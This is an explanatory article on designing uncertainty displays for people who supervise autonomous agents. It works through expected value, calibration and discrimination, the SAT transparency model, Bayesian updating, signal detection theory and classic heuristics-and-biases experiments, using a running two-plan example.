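# Displaying uncertainty to operators of intelligent agents: why probabilistic information is hard for people to use well

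## What the operator must decide and what a display can show

An uncertainty display is any number, word, picture or mark that shows an operator how uncertain something is. The operator is a person who supervises an intelligent agent and can accept, change or reject what it proposes. The agent is software, alone or in control of a machine, that plans or acts towards a goal with some independence. Designers add uncertainty displays so that operators can tell when to go along with the agent and when to step in. But people find probabilities hard to judge and use, even when those on the screen are correct.

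Some operators in 2026 look after vehicles. Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its 3,000 driverless taxis, and NASA and the aircraft maker Wisk have simulated one ground operator supervising three autonomous aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*). Other operators delegate work to software agents. In the roughly 400,000 coding sessions studied in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it.

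### A choice between two plans

Suppose an agent offers its operator two plans for a mission. Plan A has an 80% chance of success. It gains 100 points if it succeeds and loses 200 if it fails. Plan B has a 95% chance of success. It gains 60 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. The points stand for whatever the operator cares about, such as time, fuel or the loss of a vehicle.

The usual way to compare such plans is by expected value, the average worth of an option with each outcome weighted by its probability:

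- Plan A: 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 200 = 40
- Plan B: 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 100 = 52

So B is the better plan by 12 points, although A is worth more if it succeeds. If p is A's chance of success, A is better when 100p − 200(1 − p) is more than 52. That simplifies to 300p > 252, or p > 0.84, so the operator should pick A only if its chance of success is above 84%.

The decision flips only four percentage points from the displayed 80%. Operators would miss this if the display described both plans as "likely to succeed", or if they habitually read anything around 80% as "pretty safe". Simple rules don't do much better, because each ignores either the size of the prize or the chance of getting it. Choosing the plan that is more likely to succeed gives B, which happens to be right here, but it would still give B if A's chance were 90% and its expected value 70. Choosing the plan with the bigger prize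 gives A, which is wrong here.

The agent can't always do the calculation for the operator, either. It may have a good estimate of the chance that a vehicle gets through, while only the operator knows how much the mission will depend on that vehicle tomorrow. Someone then has to combine the agent's 80% with the operator's 200.

### What the numbers mean

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, that expresses how likely something is. A plan that nobody has tried has no record to count, so the agent's 80% is an estimate from some model of the world. A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often something is true before anyone considers the evidence of the particular case. If 7 in 10 earlier missions of this kind succeeded, the base rate is 70%, and good weather or a fresh map might move the estimate up.

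An operator can't tell from a single mission whether the 80% was right, because a plan with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five. Over many missions, the operator can check whether the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 80% of the plans it marks 80% succeed. If plans marked 80%, like Plan A, in fact succeed 86% of the time, an operator who trusts the display will pick the wrong plan.

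An operator needs confidence scores that have discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability of a score to separate correct cases from incorrect ones, whatever the level of the numbers. An agent that is correct 80% of the time and prints "80% sure" next to every piece of advice is perfectly calibrated, but the label is useless for deciding which advice to reject. By contrast, an agent that gave 60% to all its correct advice and 55% to all its incorrect advice would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

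*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard measure of discrimination, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the contrast more loosely, as the difference between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are errors. The looser version is more useful when thinking about operators, because they have to accept or reject one thing at a time.

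Operators need scores of their own. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave people a decision aid that was correct 75% of the time and counted how often they went along with it. Imagine an operator who receives 100 pieces of advice from an aid like that, with these results:

| | Advice correct (75) | Advice incorrect (25) |
|---|---|---|
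| Operator accepts | 66 | 10 |
| Operator rejects | 9 | 15 |

The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, here 66 of 75, or 88%. The correct rejection rate is the share of incorrect advice that the operator rejects, here 15 of 25, or 60%. The 10 cases in which the operator accepted incorrect advice are misuse, and the 9 in which the operator rejected correct advice are disuse.

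To show that a display helps operators tell good advice from bad, an experiment has to report both the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. An operator who accepts all advice has a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of zero. If a new display raises the hit rate and lowers the correct rejection rate, it may only have made operators more inclined to accept advice, whether good or bad. Researchers call a general leaning of this kind response bias.

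### Uncertain about what?

Before choosing a format, a designer has to decide what the displayed uncertainty is about. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, call this perhaps the first crucial question for anyone who communicates uncertainty. For operators of agents, the three common answers are the surroundings, the outcome of a plan, and the agent's advice.

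The first uncertainty is about the surroundings, such as whether fog will slow the vehicle down. Suppose Plan A has a 90% chance of success in clear air and 60% in fog, and the chance of fog is one in three. The average, weighted by the chance of each condition, is the 80% in the example. If a pilot then reports clear air, and fog makes no difference to Plan B, the operator should switch to A, which is now worth 70 points against B's 52. If the pilot reports fog, A is worth minus 20 and should be ruled out. The operator can use the pilot's report if the display shows "it is uncertain whether fog will slow this vehicle", but not if it shows only "80%".

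The 80% and the 95% are the plans' chances of success, not the chances that the agent's advice is right, and people easily confuse the two. If the agent recommends B, that advice is correct on the figures given. B will still fail one time in twenty, so a failed mission would not prove that the advice was bad. A high chance of success does not imply good advice either. If A's chance rose to 84%, both plans would probably succeed, but they would be worth exactly the same and the agent's choice between them would be arbitrary.

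A confidence rating is the agent's stated chance, given case by case, that its own advice or work is correct. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with an engineer who wants such a rating. Before handing a repair to a coding agent, she asks how likely the agent is to succeed. When an agent does the whole job, whether its work is correct and whether the job succeeds are nearly the same question, but they are different questions when the agent recommends one vehicle over another.

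Tatasciore and colleagues insist on separating uncertainty about the surroundings from confidence in the advice, for a practical reason. With a note about fog, the operator knows that one of the agent's inputs is in doubt but has to work out how much the fog matters. A low confidence rating already takes every input into account and signals that the operator should look harder at this case, but it doesn't show where to look.

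A probability can also rest on good or bad evidence. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, about a fact or number, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the underlying knowledge. Their example is a coin that someone has flipped and covered. If the coin is ordinary, the chance of heads is one half, with hardly any doubt about that figure. But if a trickster supplied the coin, it may have two heads, and the figure is no longer reliable. An agent could likewise print the same 80% whether it used this morning's weather report or last week's.

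### The SAT model

The best-known scheme for deciding what an agent's display should contain is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, from the US Army Research Laboratory. It lists what an operator needs to know about an agent. Transparency here means how far an interface lets an operator understand the agent's aims, reasoning and expected outcomes. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) derived the model from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is going on in a changing environment. In Endsley's account, people perceive the elements of a situation, then understand what they mean together, then project what will happen next.

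Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent considered. Level 3 covers what the agent projects will happen, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty about the projection. For Plan A, a level 1 display might show a ground vehicle, its route and its destination. Level 2 would add that the agent chose this vehicle because the drone is short of fuel. Level 3 would add the arrival time, the 80% and the warning about fog.

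*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later account of the model, describes the three levels as independent. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, and can skip the reasoning. It is less clear where uncertainty belongs. Cha, Barnes and Chen write in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (2019) that including it in level 3 goes beyond Endsley's original idea, and that experimenters later tested it separately. Level 3 also combines the fog, the 80% and, arguably, the agent's confidence in its own advice. Tatasciore and colleagues grant that confidence overlaps with level 3 but treat it as distinct, since a rating doesn't explain how the agent works.

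Chen and colleagues expect transparency to make operators' trust match an agent's reliability, and they explicitly reject more trust as the aim. Trust should be low for an unreliable agent, moderate for a middling one and high for a perfect one. Operators would then accept more of the correct advice and less of the incorrect advice, which would reduce both disuse and misuse. According to the 2018 account, operators may also trust an agent more overall when it shows its uncertainty, because they come to believe that it can detect its own limits. Higher trust ratings on a questionnaire after a display change are therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenters also report which advice operators accepted and rejected.

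Chen and colleagues also list a kind of failure that the table above leaves out, in which the operator sees that the advice is wrong, overrides it, and then chooses something equally wrong. No confidence rating will prevent this when the operator can choose freely among routes and vehicles. It can't happen when there are only two plans, because rejecting the worse one means taking the better one. Displaying more information also gives the operator more to read. The Army authors expected workload to rise with transparency unless the agent took over some of the calculation or the display combined several items in one picture.

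### The problem and four recommendations

The 2014 Army report notes that outcomes in complex environments are rarely certain, so operators have to weigh the relative uncertainty of their options as well as the expected outcomes. People do this quickly, using rules of thumb, and the results are sometimes satisfactory and sometimes wrong. Five years later, Cha and colleagues at the same laboratory defended these rules of thumb with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's argument that people are short of time rather than irrational, and that the correct calculation would often take too long to be useful.

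Chen and colleagues then offer designers four general principles:

1. Numerical probabilities "are confusing", and designers should consider alternatives such as confidence limits or ranges.
2. Graphics are easier than numbers for people to process when they want to gauge relative uncertainty.
3. In military situations, a display should present outcomes as mission success instead of the possibility of mission failure.
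4. Users need specialised training to understand predictions and the way a display represents their uncertainty, especially for extreme values and to counteract biases and illusions.

The advice about ranges is attractive in the two-plan case. If the display gives A's chance as 75% to 85%, A's expected value is between 25 and 55, and the operator can see that A might still be better than B (52). That helps if there is time to send a drone to look at the road. If there is no time, the middle of the range is still 80% and the answer is still B. Of the studies the Army authors cite in support of the advice, only Bass, Baumgart and Shepley (2013) tested something close to a range, by showing means and standard deviations graphically in an air traffic control task. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found that frequencies improved people's reasoning, but a frequency is also a number. Erev, Bornstein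 and Wallsten (1993) compared probabilities with words in bets on basketball games.

The principle about graphics covers only relative uncertainty. Two bars, one at 80% and one at 95%, show at a glance which plan is safer, but they don't show that the decision changes at 84% unless someone draws a line there.

The advice to display chances of success rather than failure is harder to assess, since "80% success" and "20% failure" are the same fact. A 95% chance of success against 80% looks like a modest advantage for B, but stating the same chances as 5% and 20% failure makes it clear that A fails four times as often. Chen and colleagues base their advice on findings that people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses and play safe when it is described in terms of gains. Playing safe favours B, which is correct when A's chance of success is 80% but would be a mistake if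 it were 90%. The recommendation therefore replaces one bias with another, and whether that is an improvement depends on the mission.

Extreme probabilities get special mention because a small change near 0 or 1 can be a large proportional change in the odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not). In the Army paper's example, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it takes the odds from 19:1 to 99:1, about a fivefold increase. In an example from Cha and colleagues, a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 takes the odds only from 1:1 to 1.22:1.

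An operator who treats the difference between 95% and 99% as small is not necessarily making a mistake. Four percentage points change expected value by the same amount anywhere on the scale, which for Plan B is 6.4 points of value. The difference becomes large when several steps must all succeed. A plan with ten independent steps, each 95% likely to work, has about a 60% chance of working as a whole, compared with about 90% if each step is 99% likely to work. The gap is also large in odds, the natural scale for an ideal user combining several pieces of evidence. Training would have to teach people when the gap matters, not only that it is bigger than it looks.

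The Army paper introduces its four principles by saying that the literature is "anything but clear" on how best to represent uncertainty, and the findings it summarizes are mixed. Some studies found that frequencies help, but others, including Griffin and Buehler (1999), found that frequencies did not remove the illusions. Graphic displays improved decisions in several experiments but not all, and did not remove people's aversion to losses. In the air traffic study, adding projected paths to a display that already showed the uncertainty did not significantly improve accuracy. The 2019 follow-up is milder about numbers, saying that probabilities may not be appropriate "by themselves" because their values may be unknown, unstable or easy to misread.

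## Theory: what a displayed probability is worth to an ideal operator

Some displays would not improve anyone's decisions, even if people read them perfectly. Theorists estimate how much a display could help by calculating its value to an ideal operator, an imaginary person who knows the payoffs, understands every number and always chooses the option with the highest expected value. No real operator can do better on average with the same information.

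### The value of information

If the agent prints 80% next to Plan A on every mission, the ideal operator always picks Plan B and gets 52 points on average. But suppose 80% is an average, and A's chance of success is 95% on half of the missions and 65% on the other half. A is then worth 85 points on the 95% missions and −5 on the 65% missions. If the display shows which probability applies, the ideal operator picks A at 95% and B at 65%, and the mean result rises to (85 + 52) / 2 = 68.5 points, a gain of 16.5 points per mission over the display that always shows 80%.

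Now suppose A's chance varies only between 78% and 82%. A is then worth between 34 and 46 points, which is always less than B. Displaying the exact chance would be worth nothing, even if it were perfectly calibrated, because it would never change the operator's choice.

The value of information is the best average result someone can get with the information, minus the best they can get without it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that this value can't be negative, since an ideal user can always ignore the display. An operator who knew in advance whether A would succeed would choose A 80% of the time and B otherwise, averaging 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 52 = 90.4 points if B's outcome doesn't depend on A's. So no display about Plan A can be worth more than 90.4 − 52 = 38.4 points.

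A display's value also depends on what the operator already knows. In the fog example, A was worth 70 points in clear air and −20 in fog, and the chance of fog was one in three. A fog display would raise the ideal operator's average from 52 to 64 points. If a pilot has already reliably reported the weather, the same display adds nothing. Amin and colleagues call this added value the marginal value of information, and they warn that an agent's test scores are a poor guide to it, because the agent may improve mainly on things its operator already knew.

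An operator's knowledge is hard to observe directly, so Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, assume that any information people use will show up in their decisions. They predict the outcome from people's decisions alone, then from the decisions together with the new information, and compare the payoffs an ideal decision-maker would get from the two predictions. In their online experiment, AI models that scored higher on this measure gave people a larger improvement over their unaided performance.

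### Combining the agent's confidence with other evidence

Suppose an agent recommends the coast road over the mountain road with 80% confidence. A driver then radios in that the coast road is slow. The operator knows from experience that drivers send such reports in 10% of cases where the agent is right to choose the coast road and in 60% of cases where it is wrong. Given the report, how likely is the agent's advice to be right?

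Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence:

P(right | report) = P(report | right) × P(right) / P(report)

The same rule holds for "wrong". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(report), which is usually the hardest term to estimate, and leaves the rule in odds form:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | right) / P(report | wrong)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one answer over the other. A confidence of 80% is odds of 4:1, and the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. Multiplying the two gives new odds of 4:6, which is a probability of 40%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such recommendations, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A report comes with 8 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so 8 of the 20 recommendations with a report are right. If the two possible errors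 are equally bad, the operator should now reject the advice.

This works only if the agent has not already taken the driver's report into account. If the agent has already lowered its confidence to 80% because of the report, the odds are still 4:1. An operator who multiplies them by one sixth counts the report twice and will reject advice that is right four times out of five.

Double counting evidence can also make people too sure. In a medical example from Amin and colleagues, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag has a likelihood ratio of 70, which raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83.1% if they rest on separate evidence. But if both flags come from the same X-ray and always agree, the chance stays at 6.5%.

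Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and they model a person who always makes it when estimating some quantity. Advice from any agent, however weak, improves the person's estimates if they already have less than half of the evidence behind it, but if they have more than half, a weak agent makes their estimates worse. Suppose the person's evidence is as informative as their background knowledge, the agent is half as informative as the person, and the person already has 80% of the agent's evidence. By the paper's formulas, the average squared error is 0.500 without the agent, 0.493 for an ideal user of the advice, and 0.528 for the person who double-counts. The model is theoretical and assumes bell-shaped errors, but it shows that accurate advice can hurt someone who doesn't know where it came from.

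An operator who wants to adjust an agent's probability needs to know what evidence has already gone into it. This is an argument for showing the agent's reasoning (level 2 of the SAT model) next to its probabilities. Chen and colleagues suggested that a hurried operator could skip the reasoning, but that is safe only if the operator will simply follow the number.

### Odds near certainty

In the Army report's example, a rise from 95% to 99% multiplies the odds by about 5.2. Evidence with that likelihood ratio would also raise a probability of 50% to 84%. The rise from 95% is only four percentage points because a probability can't exceed 100%, but it cuts failures from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100. The two changes are the same size on a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where independent pieces of evidence add up.

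Whether the difference should change a decision depends on the payoffs. If success gains 1 point and failure loses 50, a plan is worth taking only if its chance of success is above 50/51, or about 98%, so a plan at 99% is acceptable and one at 95% is not. A display that rounded to the nearest five percentage points would be dangerous here because it would show "100%" for both a plan with a 98% chance of success and one with a 99.9% chance, although the first fails 20 times as often.

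### When to accept advice: signal detection theory

Operators often can't assign a likelihood ratio to what they see. They look over the agent's proposal and form an impression of how good it is. Signal detection theory describes decisions based on such impressions. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the theory to the 19th-century idea that a sensation is a noisy measurement. Correct advice looks better than incorrect advice on average, but either can look good or bad.

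In the simplest version, the impression is a number, x. Its values form one bell curve for correct advice and another, with the same spread but a lower centre, for incorrect advice. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. An operator with a d′ of 0 can't tell correct advice from incorrect. The operator accepts the advice if x is above a cut-off, the criterion c, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting.

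Researchers calculate both from an operator's record:

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(misuse rate)
- c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(misuse rate)]

The misuse rate is the share of incorrect advice that the operator accepts. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The operator in the earlier table has a hit rate of 88% and a misuse rate of 40%, which give a d′ of 1.43 and a c of −0.46.

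The ideal criterion follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the chance that the advice is right before the operator looks at it. When the curves are centred on +d′/2 and −d′/2, the likelihood ratio of an impression x works out as e to the power d′x. If the two errors cost the same, the operator should accept whenever the odds that the advice is right are better than even:

p/(1 − p) × e^(d′x) > 1

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the ideal cut-off:

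c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology paper, applies the same formula to people who get yes-or-no cues from an automated aid. The numerator is the log-odds that the advice is wrong, so a confidence rating should move the criterion in proportion to its log-odds. With a d′ of 2, the criterion should be about −0.20 when the advice is 60% likely to be right and −1.10 when it is 90% likely to be right. Raising that probability from 95% to 99% should move the criterion by 0.83, almost as far as raising it from 60% to 90%.

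| Ideal operator, d′ = 2 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −0.20 | −1.10 |
| Hit rate | 89% | 98% |
| Correct rejection rate | 79% | 46% |
| All decisions correct | 85% | 93% |

At 90% confidence, the ideal operator accepts more than half of the incorrect advice, because a stricter operator would reject so much correct advice that total errors would rise. A low correct rejection rate on high-confidence advice is therefore not evidence of over-reliance.

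The gain from the ratings is modest. Suppose half of the advice comes with 60% confidence and half with 90%. An ideal operator who knew only the average, 75%, would use a single criterion of −0.55 and make 87.3% of decisions correctly. With the ratings, the operator would make 88.8% correctly. An operator with a d′ of 1 gains more, but accuracy still rises only from 77.7% to 80.3%. An experiment with a few dozen participants could easily miss an effect of this size.

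A moderately wrong criterion also reduces the number of correct decisions only slightly. The operator in the earlier table got advice that was right 75% of the time, so the ideal criterion was −0.77, well below the operator's actual criterion of −0.46. Adopting the ideal criterion would raise the number of correct decisions only from 81 in 100 to about 82.

The ideal criterion depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* uses the example of a commuter who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive. Cycling in the rain and driving on a dry day are both mistakes, but they may not be equally bad. The formula accounts for this by multiplying (1 − p)/p by the cost of accepting wrong advice divided by the cost of rejecting right advice. If accepting wrong advice costs three times as much, the ideal criterion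 at 90% confidence goes from −1.10 to −0.55.

How much an operator gains also depends on how they combine their own judgement with the agent's. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes several strategies for doing this. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The table applies some of the strategies to an operator with a d′ of 2, assuming mostly blue and mostly orange images are equally common and the operator's errors are unrelated to the aid's.

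| Strategy | Decisions correct |
|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 84% |
| Toss a coin when the two disagree | 89% |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | 92% |
| Always follow the aid | 93% |
| Shift the criterion ideally after each yes-or-no judgement | 95% |
| Weigh the strength of the aid's evidence ideally against one's own | 96% |

An ideal operator gains less than two percentage points from seeing how strong the aid's evidence is. An operator who tosses coins would gain more than that by following the aid every time instead. Real participants did about as well as the least efficient strategies Bartlett and McCarley modelled.

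### The rational-agent benchmark

An experimenter can calculate the ideal operator's score before recruiting anyone. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing this for every study of a display. It compares participants with an ideal operator who knows how the experimenters generated the cases. This operator's average score without the display is the baseline, and the average score with it is the benchmark. The difference is the value of information, the most that the display could contribute.

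In one example, someone has to decide each night whether to salt a car park. Salting needlessly loses 10 points, and failing to salt before a freeze loses 100. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees with equal probability, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%. Without a display of the standard deviation, the best policy is never to salt, which scores an average of −7.96 points a night. With the display, an ideal operator salts on the two riskier kinds of night and scores −5.69, so the display is worth 2.27 points a night. A display of only the expected temperature would be worth nothing, because that is 5°C every night.

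When a participant falls short of the benchmark, the method divides the shortfall into three parts:

- Information loss is the value missing from the display itself, compared with the most informative display in the study. The display with only the expected temperature loses 100%.
- Belief loss is the value that the display contains but that leaves no trace in the participant's responses.
- Optimization loss is the value that the participant picked up but failed to turn into good choices.

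To separate belief loss from optimization loss, Wu and colleagues ask how well an ideal player would score using only the participant's responses. Suppose an operator reads the two-plan display upside down, choosing A when A's chance is 65% and B when A's chance is 95%. This operator averages 23.5, far below the 52 for ignoring the display. But anyone who knew about the mix-up could reverse the choices and score the full 68.5, so the operator has no belief loss and a very large optimization loss. An operator who always chooses B has a belief loss of 100%.

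That second verdict may be unfair. The operator may have seen the difference between 65% and 95% but wrongly thought that even 95% was too risky. A choice between two options reveals little about what someone believes, and Wu and colleagues recommend asking participants for probabilities as well. Experimenters also often don't tell participants how common each kind of case is, although the ideal player knows. The method counts the resulting errors as optimization loss, even if the participants reasoned well from the information they had.

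A result can look less impressive when compared with what people could achieve without the display. In a 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people used displays of bus arrival times to decide when to leave for the stop. With the best display, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the optimal payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time would average 92%, 90% and 96% of the optimum in the three scenarios. Participants also had little incentive to use the display, because reading it perfectly would have raised their pay by less than 10%.

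Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, adapt the method to decisions about whether to accept advice. Their baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer. They then measure two losses separately, one from accepting too much or too little advice overall and the other from accepting it in the wrong cases. These roughly resemble bias (c) and sensitivity (d′) in signal detection theory.

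They applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did accept its answers too often, but the reanalysis found that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the shortfall from the ideal score came from failing to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the main estimate of the ideal score fits the particular questions too closely and is probably too high, though a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. If the finding holds more widely, warnings that make operators generally more sceptical will do little to improve their decisions.

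### Where the standard stops being useful

Unlike the ideal operator, real operators often don't know the payoffs. If the loss from a failed Plan A is 400 points instead of 200, A needs a chance of success above 90.4% to beat B, compared with 84% before. The display that distinguishes 95% missions from 65% ones is then worth 11.5 points instead of 16.5. A designer who draws a line on the screen at 84% is therefore assuming a particular value for the vehicle. Guo and colleagues' 2025 paper partly addresses this problem for researchers by calculating the value of information under a family of payoff rules and looking at the worst case. This method can show that a display is useful for many purposes, but not which plan an operator should choose.

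The ideal operator also thinks instantly and without effort, but a real operator who checks advice has less time for other vehicles. Suppose following wrong advice loses 100 points, and a check takes time worth 15 points and always reveals an error. Checking is then worthwhile only when confidence is below 85%. If half of the advice has 60% confidence and half has 90%, an operator without ratings should check everything, losing 15 points per piece of advice. With ratings, the operator can check only the doubtful half and accept an expected loss of 10 points on each of the rest, which lowers the average loss to 12.5 points. Tatasciore and colleagues draw on theories of supervision with a similar prediction, that people attend to information according to what they expect to gain from it. A confidence rating can therefore help direct attention even when it is too vague to use in a calculation.

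Rules of thumb save the same scarce resources. "Choose A if its chance is at least 85%" can be applied at a glance, and with the original payoffs it differs from the ideal rule only between 84% and 85%, where following it loses at most 3 points. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can even outperform elaborate calculations. When data are scarce, a method that estimates many weights will fit accidents of the past, while a rule that ignores most of the information has less to get wrong. This objection doesn't apply to the two-plan calculation if its probabilities are sound. But if the agent's 80% comes from a handful of earlier missions, the calculation may be no better than a good rule of thumb.

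Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in a 2009 paper on two conditions for trusting it: the environment must be regular enough to predict, and people must have had the chance to learn its regularities from feedback. An operator who has supervised one agent through thousands of similar missions may meet both conditions. But operators seldom find out how a rejected plan would have turned out, and an update to the agent's software can make their experience out of date.

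## Laboratory studies of how people judge probabilities

To judge a probability correctly, an operator must combine the agent's confidence, the base rate and any new evidence. People do this by estimating, and since the 1960s psychologists have studied how, mostly by giving students short written problems with known answers. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people replace the question of how probable something is with an easier one, such as how typical it looks or how readily examples come to mind. These rules of thumb, or heuristics, are usually good enough. The experiments concentrate on problems where they fail, because researchers can tell from the errors which rule someone is using.

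### Resemblance and base rates

In one experiment, participants read short personality descriptions, supposedly picked at random from a group of 100 professionals, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants heard that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse.

Suppose a description fits 40% of engineers and 10% of lawyers. In the group with 70 engineers, it fits 28 engineers and 3 lawyers, so the chance that it belongs to an engineer is 28/31, or 90%. In the group with 30 engineers, it fits 12 engineers and 7 lawyers, and the chance is 12/19, or 63%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule in odds form, with a likelihood ratio of 4:

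- 70 engineers: 70/30 × 4 = 28/3
- 30 engineers: 30/70 × 4 = 12/7

The odds that the person described is an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the group with more engineers, whatever the description, but participants gave nearly the same answers for both groups. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging by representativeness, or how closely the description resembled their idea of an engineer, which doesn't depend on how many engineers are in the group.

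Participants understood base rates, since they correctly answered 70% or 30% when they were given no description. But when they read about Dick, a married 30-year-old with no children who had high ability and was well liked by his colleagues, both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%. The description contained nothing about his job, so they should have stayed with the base rate.

An operator who ignores base rates would diagnose a failing gearbox from a vibration that sounds like gearbox failure, even in a fleet where gearboxes almost never fail and panels often rattle. But participants' answers came much closer to Bayes' rule when Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988) let them draw the descriptions from an urn themselves. People may ignore a base rate partly because they don't believe that the sampling was random.

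People also ignore sample size when they judge probability by resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman told 95 students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which would record more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller hospital would record more, about 55 days compared with 25, because small samples stray further from the average. But 53 students thought the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. Operators could make the same mistake with an agent that has succeeded in 9 of its first 10 missions, which is much weaker evidence of reliability than 90 successes in 100.

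### Ease of recall and starting numbers

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people listened to lists of well-known men and women and then said which sex appeared more often on each list. They wrongly picked whichever sex had the more famous names on that list. Similarly, an operator who watched a vehicle burn last week may think a fire is more likely today than the fleet's records justify.

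Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting number when making an estimate. In one study, experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

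Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. An agent's estimate of 80% is also a natural anchor, but staying close to it is a mistake only if the operator has good independent evidence, such as a driver's report that the agent hasn't received.

Anchoring also affects judgements of plans with several steps. People preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (putting the marble back each time) than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The single draw is slightly more likely to win, at 50% against 48%. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the 90% and adjust too little. By the same reasoning, people underestimate the chance that at least one of many parts will fail. A display that gives the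 chance of success for each step of a plan should therefore also give the chance that all the steps will work, since few operators will work this out correctly themselves.

### Counting possibilities

People often list the possible outcomes and treat each as equally likely. This works for dice but gives the wrong answer in the Monty Hall problem, the Army report's main example of how people misjudge probabilities.

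A contestant chooses one of three doors. One hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three and the host then has to leave the car behind the remaining door. Most people think the chances are even because two doors are left.

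That answer depends on the rule the host follows. Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, give a general formula. If the contestant picks door 1, the host reveals a goat behind door 3, and the car was equally likely to be behind any door, it becomes

P(staying wins) = a / (a + b)

Here a is the chance that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1, and b is the chance that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 2.

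| Host's rule | a | b | Staying wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat, choosing at random if both other doors hide one | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Always reveals a goat, using door 3 if possible | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens one of the other two doors at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door only if the contestant's first choice was right | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Many published versions of the puzzle failed to state the rule. Mueser and Granberg think people do badly because they use cues that work well in similar situations. Suppose a truck is lost in one of three valleys, and an operator has sent a search team to the first. If a drone happens to fly over the third valley and finds it empty, the truck is equally likely to be in either of the other two. The odds would be different if software that knew the truck's location had chosen which empty valley to show and was not allowed to show the first.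 An operator therefore needs to know both what a display has ruled out and why.

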